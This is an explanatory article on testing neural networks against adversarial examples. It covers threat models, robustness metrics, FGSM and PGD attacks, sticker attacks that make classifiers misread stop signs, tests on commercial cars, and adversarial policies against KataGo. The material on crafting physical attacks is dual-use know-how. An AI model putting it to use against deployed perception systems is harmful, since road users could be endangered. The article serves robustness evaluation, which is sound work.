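# Testing neural networks against adversarial examples before deployment: attacks, benchmarks and false assurance

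## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while the correct answer stays the same. In the usual illustration, a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights) correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Someone then changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network labels the altered photograph as another animal.

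Researchers use adversarial examples to test a network before deployment. They attack the network themselves and count how often its answers stay correct. This count measures the network's robustness, but most of the difficulty is in interpreting it.

### Classifiers, logits and gradients

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, makes a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Call the list $x$. The network turns $x$ into one score for each class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$, and a function named softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

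$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

$F(x)_i$ serves as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$, and the classifier's answer, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits but exaggerates their relative differences. With two classes, logits of 5 and 2 become probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, while logits of 50 and 20 become 1 and 0 to 12 decimal places.

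Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. It is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. Training computes how the loss changes as each weight changes, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes as each *input* value changes. This is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For the small image above, it is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per input value, and the attacker uses their signs to decide which values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss. The software that trains networks can compute this gradient quickly.

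### How researchers found adversarial examples

The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, while keeping the email readable.

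Attacks that follow the gradient came about a decade later. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files from counts of keywords in the file's structure. Adding an object to a PDF is easy but deleting one tends to corrupt the file, so the attack could only increase the counts. It still got past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, in almost every case with as few as 5 to 10 added keywords.

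In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the weakness in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label they had chosen. They report success on every image they tried, for every network they studied, from small ones that read handwritten digits to AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs. In one set of photographs, the altered versions look just like the originals, but AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich".

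Two of their other results matter for testing. Adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another, a tendency now known as transfer. Among their digit classifiers, between 2% and 87% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair of networks. Random noise was also a poor substitute for an attack. The networks still classified about half of the digits correctly under noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but classified none correctly under adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread.

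Recent papers, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), still credit Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli call that starting point a misconception. The credit seems fair for deep networks, but people working on spam and malware detection had already encountered the underlying problem.

### The threat model

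Nobody can check a claim that a network is "robust" without knowing what it should be robust to. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore say that every defence should have a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be allowed to change. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

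An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered input $x'$ gets any wrong label, $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong label $t$, $C(x') = t$. In some settings, only one kind of error matters to the attacker. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants the detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector labels a harmless program malicious.

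As for what the attacker may change, most research allows any alteration up to a fixed size. That limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and it needs a way of measuring size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three in wide use. Writing $\delta = x' - x$ for the change:

- $L_0$ is the number of values that differ at all.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
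- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances can differ greatly for the same change to a picture. Turning one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on all three. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, about 3% of the range from dark to bright, gives an $L_\infty$ distance of only 0.03 and an $L_2$ distance of 1.7, but an $L_0$ distance of 3,072, the largest possible. (For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels instead of altered values, which would make it 1,024.) A budget can therefore be interpreted only if the distance measure is given, and a network that withstands one kind of change may fail under another.

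The budget is meant to keep the correct answer fixed, on the assumption that a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a small enough change. No formula captures human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and real attackers have no reason to keep to one. A malware author, for example, can rewrite as much of a program as he likes provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues still defend testing with small changes, because a network that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, though passing does not imply safety against them. They add that an adversarial example outside the declared budget may be useful to know about, but does not refute a claim of robustness within it.

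In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and knows how any defence works. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attackers into three groups. Some can query the model and see its probabilities, others see only the final label, and others build a substitute model and rely on adversarial examples transferring from it to the target.

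Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing by default. They apply a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design and to keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. A network that resists every white-box attack within the budget also resists every black-box attack within it, but a network that resists every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box one.

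### Accuracy under attack, and distance to the nearest error

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget. If $A(x_i)$ is the input that attack $A$ returns for test image $x_i$, and the test set holds $N$ images, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(A(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

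where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Some papers report an attack success rate instead, and for untargeted attacks that figure leaves out images the classifier got wrong from the start. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack overturns 600 of those answers. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 30%, and the attack success rate is 67%.

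The other common measure drops the fixed budget. The smallest adversarial distance of an image is the size of the least change that produces an error:

$$d(x) = \min_{x' :\, C(x') \neq y} \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

An image that the classifier already gets wrong has a distance of zero. If we knew $d(x)$ for every test image, we could calculate accuracy under the worst possible attack at any budget $\epsilon$ as the share of images with $d(x) > \epsilon$. Plotting that share against $\epsilon$ gives a curve, and Dong and colleagues argue for reporting measured curves of this kind instead of single points. In their experiments, one defence could beat another at a small budget and lose to it at a larger one, so the result of a comparison at a single $\epsilon$ can depend on which value is chosen.

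For a deep network, unfortunately, computing either $d(x)$ or the worst-case accuracy exactly is usually out of reach. Researchers estimate them by running attacks.

### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to solve completely. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides between two classes by the sign of the total:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Take 3,072 inputs, with every weight either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and an image whose score is 0.5. The attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and wants the score below zero. The best move is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255. No single input changes visibly, and each contributes only about 0.0003 to the score. But all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, and together they come to

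$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96.$$

The score falls from 0.5 to about $-0.46$, which puts the image in the other class. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled out, and the typical shift would have been about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to measure what an attacker can do.

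Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general form of this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The shift grows with $n$ while the $L_\infty$ size of the change stays the same. They tested this attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%, although the digits, which are nearly black and white, remained readable.

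They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their parts behave almost linearly. Testing does not depend on this hypothesis. The gradient of a linear score is the list of weights $w$ at every point, and for small changes around $x$, a deep network's gradient at $x$ plays the same role as $w$.

In the linear case, no other change within the budget can lower the score further, so the smallest adversarial distance is $0.5 / (0.01 \times 3{,}072) \approx 0.016$, or a little over 4/255. Any smaller change is certain to fail, though this calculation ignores inputs that start too close to 0 or 1 to move the full amount.

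### What an attack can establish

A deep network has no such formula. Its gradient varies from place to place, so an attack that follows the gradient may find an adversarial example that isn't the nearest one, or may miss examples that exist. If an attack succeeds with a change of 6/255, the smallest adversarial distance is at most 6/255, which is an upper bound on robustness. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the output on a given input. If it covers changes up to 1/255, the distance must be greater than 1/255, which is a lower bound. If an attack searches as fully as its method allows within 4/255 and finds nothing, neither bound changes, because an adversarial example may still exist at 2/255 in a direction the attack didn't search.

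Carlini and Wagner distinguish between attacks, which give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and proofs, which give a lower bound. They add that an upper bound from weak attacks may be useless. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, restates the distinction in terms of risk, with a successful attack giving the minimum risk that a system faces and a proof giving the maximum.

The same holds for a whole test set. Suppose that an attack within 8/255 leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. For each image in the missing 40%, the tester has an input, altered or not, that anyone can feed to the network to confirm the error. This attack found no errors on the other 60% of images, but another attack might, so accuracy under the worst possible attack could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Certificates for a quarter of the images would narrow the range to between 25% and 60%, and a better attack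 might lower the upper limit. If skilled people have tried hard to break the network and failed, that is some reason for confidence, but it can't be converted into a figure for robust accuracy.

The PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues is an early example of robustness being overestimated because the attack was weak. Their basic attack easily beat the linear detectors but mostly stalled on neural networks, which at first looked much more robust. The networks' score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient there was close to zero and the search had no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the search could move again, and it evaded the same networks far more often.

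## Why test with adversarial examples before deployment?

Developers have two reasons to test with adversarial examples, even though it takes more work than measuring accuracy and an attack that finds nothing proves little. First, some systems face opponents, such as spammers and malware authors, who gain when the system fails. Second, a deliberate search for errors can find failures that average accuracy hides, and these may matter even in a system that nobody wants to attack.

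### What a random test set misses

The usual test of a classifier counts its errors on inputs drawn at random from the same source as the training data. This estimates how often the network will fail on such inputs. If it fails on one in a billion of them, a random test set of 10,000 has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a failure. Such a rare failure may be tolerable when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds one of these inputs can submit it repeatedly and make the network fail every time.

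A larger random test sample doesn't show how a network will handle an opponent's inputs, because those come from a different distribution. For example, a spammer rewrites a message until it gets through, so the messages a spam filter receives after deployment depend partly on the filter itself.

Random testing also weights each situation by its share of the data. A network can misjudge an entire kind of situation and still score close to 100% if the test set contains almost no examples of it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that learned systems may fail in ways unlike the past failures of people or ordinary software, and that the error rate on data held back from training won't necessarily reveal these failures.

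### Systems with real opponents

Gilmer and colleagues describe several systems that people already try to fool. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, and viewers won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Spammers design images from scratch to get their advertisements past filters. A person on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that a security guard would take for an ordinary face. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition doesn't even need to look ordinary, because no guard is watching.

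These opponents differ greatly in how freely they can choose the input. The streamer must preserve particular content and the spammer must deliver some advertisement, while the thief can show the phone anything. None of them has to keep changes too small to notice, which matters in the dispute over whether the standard tests are realistic.

### Attacks that survive a camera

Early experiments on images altered the file that went into the network. A car or a security camera takes its own pictures, and it was unclear whether small alterations would survive changes in angle, lighting and blur. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested this in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* using Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs whose weights they had. For each attack and size of alteration, they printed clean and altered versions of 102 random images on an office printer, photographed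 the pages with a handheld phone, and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. They didn't control the lighting or angle carefully, so that ordinary variation could spoil the attack.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy under three attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The accuracy on clean photographs varies because each attack was tested on its own random set of images.

| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of clean prints |
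|---|---|---|---|
| One large step away from the correct class | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many small steps away from the correct class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The one-step attack, which changes every value by the full budget as in the linear example, was almost as effective after its images were printed and photographed. The attack that was nearly perfect on image files did worst in print. Kurakin and colleagues think that the small-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. If a system will get its input from a camera, the attack that does best on files may therefore be the wrong one to test with.

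"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also reports a test in which the attacker chooses the image. The test printed and photographed only images that the classifier got right when clean and confidently wrong when altered. With the one-step attack, accuracy on the photographs was 5%, compared with 36% for random images. Robust accuracy is an average over random images, so it can overstate the robustness of a system whose attackers choose their own images. The same selection didn't help the small-step attacks, and accuracy against them was higher than on random images.

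*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the experiment with a newer phone and budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary digital attacks, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the researchers used the classifier's answers on the photographs to guide the attack, accuracy fell to zero in many conditions. Testing with only the ordinary attacks would have made printing look like a good defence.

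### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered the object itself. They wanted stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit from many positions, so they searched for one design that worked across many photographs of the sign:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[ L\big(F(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, t\big) \Big]$$

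The mask $M$ confines the change $\delta$ to chosen patches of the sign, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises the size of the change. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss for the attacker's chosen label $t$ over photographs $x_i$, some real and some synthetic, from different distances and angles. $T_i$ moves the stickers to where they would appear in photograph $i$. A low average means the same stickers work from most positions.

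"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" describes tests of stickers designed to make a classifier misread a stop sign. The researchers' own sign classifier got 91% of ordinary test images right. From 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away, one pattern of black and white stickers made it read the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time. A pattern that imitated graffiti worked from 10 of the 15. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The classifier read the sign correctly in every sampled frame when the sign had no stickers, but the first pattern made it read the wrong speed limit in 84.8% of them. Stickers made for a second classifier worked against it in 87.5% of the frames.

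The stickers are visible, so this is a different threat model from an invisible change, though a driver would still recognise a stop sign. The experiment also gave the attacker considerable help, because Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the share of pictures given the intended wrong label fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although both still misclassified the sign in at least 90% of cases. The experiment did not test detection, and a car has to find a sign in the scene before it can classify it.

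### What happened with commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign recogniser. To find out how far such results generalise, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from popular brands, all model year 2023 or 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. Because manufacturers don't publish their models, the researchers designed the stickers against two public sign detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

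Some of the cars recognise stop signs, some recognise 25 mph signs, and one recognises both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The researchers tested each combination in three runs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. The car recognised the sign on every run in 28 combinations and on no run in the other two, so the attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other academic models.

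Part of the explanation may be what they call spatial memorisation. In three of the cars, once the system had detected a sign, it kept the result until the car passed that spot. When the researchers showed a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, these cars kept the detection. This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to prevent every detection. If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a stop sign and an attack defeats each one with 90% probability, the attack defeats all 20 about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Making a false sign appear becomes easier, because one detection is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of success at each of 20 moments would succeed 88% of the time. When the researchers recalculated published results to account for memorisation, some hiding attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with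 full access to the model.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were on the stop-sign recognition of a car that had memory. These systems evidently differ from the academic models in some other way that outsiders can't see.

The study is still the best check here on the academic results, and it gives little support to the idea that stickers from a published paper will fool most cars. But it doesn't show that the cars are safe, because the attackers had no access to the real systems, and the two attacks that worked did so more reliably than the original results would suggest. The sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues had a reported transfer rate of 18.9% but worked three times out of three on one car. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third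 of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems generous, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. The lesson for manufacturers is to test the whole system, including its memory, with access that outsiders lack.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a favourable test of whether a good enough system can be free of serious weaknesses. Go programs play far better than people do, and they learn by playing against themselves, so they have practised against a strong opponent from the start.

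Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversarial program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run the network to predict KataGo's replies but couldn't see its weights. It made only legal moves, steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudged. This stretches the definition of an adversarial example, since nobody alters an existing input.

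The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

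This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, so its success comes from a particular weakness in KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, which was like running a very large random test, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited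 the flaw before.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions, which nearly eliminated losses to the original adversary. But after further training against the repaired program, the adversary used a variation on the same trick to win 47% of games at 4,096 steps per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was to blame. When the defended programs used 65,536 search steps per move, newly trained adversaries beat the first in 56% of games, the second in 42% and the third in 78%. All of these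 adversaries used some form of the ring attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defended program beat all the adversaries it had trained against. An adversary trained separately, with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 steps per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and that the difficulty is defending against new ones. People find the different rings much alike and about equally easy to handle, but the program's training on some of them didn't carry over well to others.

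The Go results are strong evidence that high average skill doesn't guarantee reliability in the worst case, but they don't show how common such gaps are. Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the programs in these experiments all learned mainly by playing themselves. Still, some of the usual explanations for such failures don't apply to Go, because the attacker can only choose legal moves and playing well doesn't inherently conflict with resisting attack.

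### Are small-perturbation tests realistic?

The most common test lets the attacker make only a small change to a random image. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, one of the researchers behind the early attacks, argue that this rarely matches a real threat. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need an altered input that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. An attacker might prefer a subtle change to avoid suspicion for longer, but can usually use an obvious one instead.

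Their best-known example is the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss it can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow down in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Likewise, a person who wants to pass as someone else at a guarded checkpoint would do better with a disguise that also fools the guard than with a pattern that fools only the software.

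Critics also object to how researchers measure the size of a change to an image. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large change under any of the usual measures. A network could therefore resist every change within the size limit used in testing and still fail on many larger ones that nobody would notice.

Another objection is that real attackers use simple tactics, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, from universities and companies including Norton and Meta, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they couldn't identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for network intrusion detectors.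 Outsiders can't see such a detector's weights and can't easily query it, so the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model. Defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources there and bring little benefit.

Lists of real incidents don't settle the matter either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

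These objections seem right about what a small-perturbation test can show, and they fit the caution from Carlini and colleagues that a bad score is more informative about realistic attacks than a good one. To test against opponents, a developer has to give the attack the same freedom the opponents have, and should probably try the easy tricks first.

The point about gradients is a weaker argument against testing. Testers use gradients to search faster, but an attacker could still find the same errors by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses this objection by modelling an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best instead of following the gradient. The Go expert didn't compute gradients either. Finding the ring attack took more than 2,000 days of graphics processor time, but once the games were available, a person could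 copy it by hand.

The owner of a spam filter can collect the messages that get through and retrain the filter on them, so a few early failures may do little harm. Learning from failures after deployment is much less attractive for a car, because the first failure may be a crash.

Neither objection applies to the search for hidden failures, because that search doesn't depend on there being an attacker. But it can also use changes other than tiny ones to pixels. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around in the background of a picture sometimes made a detector miss other objects, and searching through changes like these may be more useful for a car. They also warn about how developers use the results, since a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary stop signs more often is not obviously an improvement.

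## How does an attack find an adversarial example?

Most attacks on image classifiers try to solve the same optimisation problem, which is to change the input as little as possible while making the network give a wrong answer. With $\delta$ for the change and $t$ for the label the attacker wants, the targeted version is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

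The last condition keeps all $n$ input values within the valid range from dark to bright. An untargeted attack only needs $C(x+\delta) \neq y$.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of published attacks, divides attacks into two families. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, as in the formula above. Fixed-budget attacks look for the change within a budget $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget, whereas one run of a fixed-budget attack estimates it only at the chosen $\epsilon$.

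### An example with two inputs

Take a classifier with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and suppose that the correct class's logit exceeds the other class's by a margin of $2a - b$. The classifier is right while the margin is positive. At the point (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.5, and the attacker has to bring it down to zero. (At exactly zero the classes tie, so a real attack goes a hair further.)

The points with zero margin form a straight line, and the shortest $L_2$ path to that line is perpendicular to it. The smallest $L_2$ change is therefore $(-0.2, 0.1)$, which has length about 0.224 and leads to (0.3, 0.6). Under $L_\infty$, the best change is to lower $a$ and raise $b$ by 1/6 each. Under $L_0$, changing one input is enough, for example lowering $a$ by 0.25.

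A deep network has no simple decision boundary, so a white-box attacker has to search for an adversarial example by computing the network's output and gradient at one point after another.

### The L-BFGS attack

The condition $C(x+\delta) = t$ is awkward for a search that follows gradients, because a label is either right or wrong and gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

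$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\lVert \delta \rVert + L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $L(x+\delta, t)$ is the loss computed as if $t$ were the correct label, so lowering it makes $t$ more probable. They minimised the sum with a version of L-BFGS that accepts limits on each variable. L-BFGS is a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients.

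The constant $c$ sets the price of distance. If it is too high, the best solution is to leave the image almost alone, and the label doesn't change. If it is too low, the solution goes much further than it needs to. The attack therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of $c$ and keeps the closest adversarial example. (The original paper asks for the smallest $c$ that works, which looks like a slip, since a $c$ near zero puts almost no limit on the change.)

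This method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search can stop at a point that isn't the true minimum. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise notes that the distance any minimum-norm attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum distance.

An advantage of the penalty form is that attackers can add further terms to it, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out. The stop-sign attack, for example, added a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The main drawback was the amount of computation required. Goodfellow and colleagues considered the L-BFGS attack too slow for training networks on adversarial examples, which was one reason to look for a faster method.

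### The fast gradient sign method

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It starts from a straight-line approximation to the loss near the image:

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

As with the linear classifier in the earlier worked example, the best change under an $L_\infty$ budget moves every value by the full $\epsilon$, here in the direction given by the sign of its gradient:

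$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either way the attack needs only one gradient.

FGSM is exact for a two-class linear classifier. In the two-input example, it moves from (0.5, 0.5) in the direction $(-1, 1)$ and reaches the boundary at $\epsilon = 1/6$, the smallest $\epsilon$ at which any $L_\infty$ attack can reach it. That boundary point is about 0.236 from the starting point in $L_2$, slightly farther than the optimum of 0.224, so an attack that is optimal under one distance may not be optimal under another.

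The attack worked well on deep networks for such a crude method. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25. A maxout network, a type of deep network built from piecewise-linear parts, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers would therefore have caught few of these errors.

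They took this success as support for their view that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this view. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a straight path through the input space crosses a series of regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one. The study found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an image and the adversarial example their own attack finds, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the logit can change in many short linear segments and still follow a nearly straight line overall.

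Testing with FGSM depends on the approximation holding over the whole distance $\epsilon$. If the gradient changes along the way, FGSM keeps going in a direction that was right only at the start.

### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as Kurakin and colleagues did in the attacks they printed and photographed. The version now in general use is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test:

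$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection just clips each value separately.

Suppose a value starts at 0.500, the budget is 8/255 and each step is 2/255. The value must then stay between 0.469 and 0.531. Four upward steps take it to the upper limit. A fifth would take it to 0.539, so the projection puts it back at 0.531. If the gradient changes sign later, the value can come down again, which is impossible in a one-step attack. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

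PGD can still get stuck on a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than at all neighbouring points but lower than somewhere else within the budget. To reduce this risk, testers usually run the attack several times, each from a random point within the budget, and count the image as broken if any run breaks it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from these restarts, especially against networks trained to be robust.

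To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. From this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist that such methods rarely reach.

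Even so, attacks with more steps and restarts found more errors. The table shows the results for an MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training. In this method, the developer attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.3.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
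| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

A tester who stopped at FGSM would have reported an error rate of 4.4%, while the most thorough run gave 10.7%. Every row uses the same network, so a figure for "accuracy under PGD" means little without the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts.

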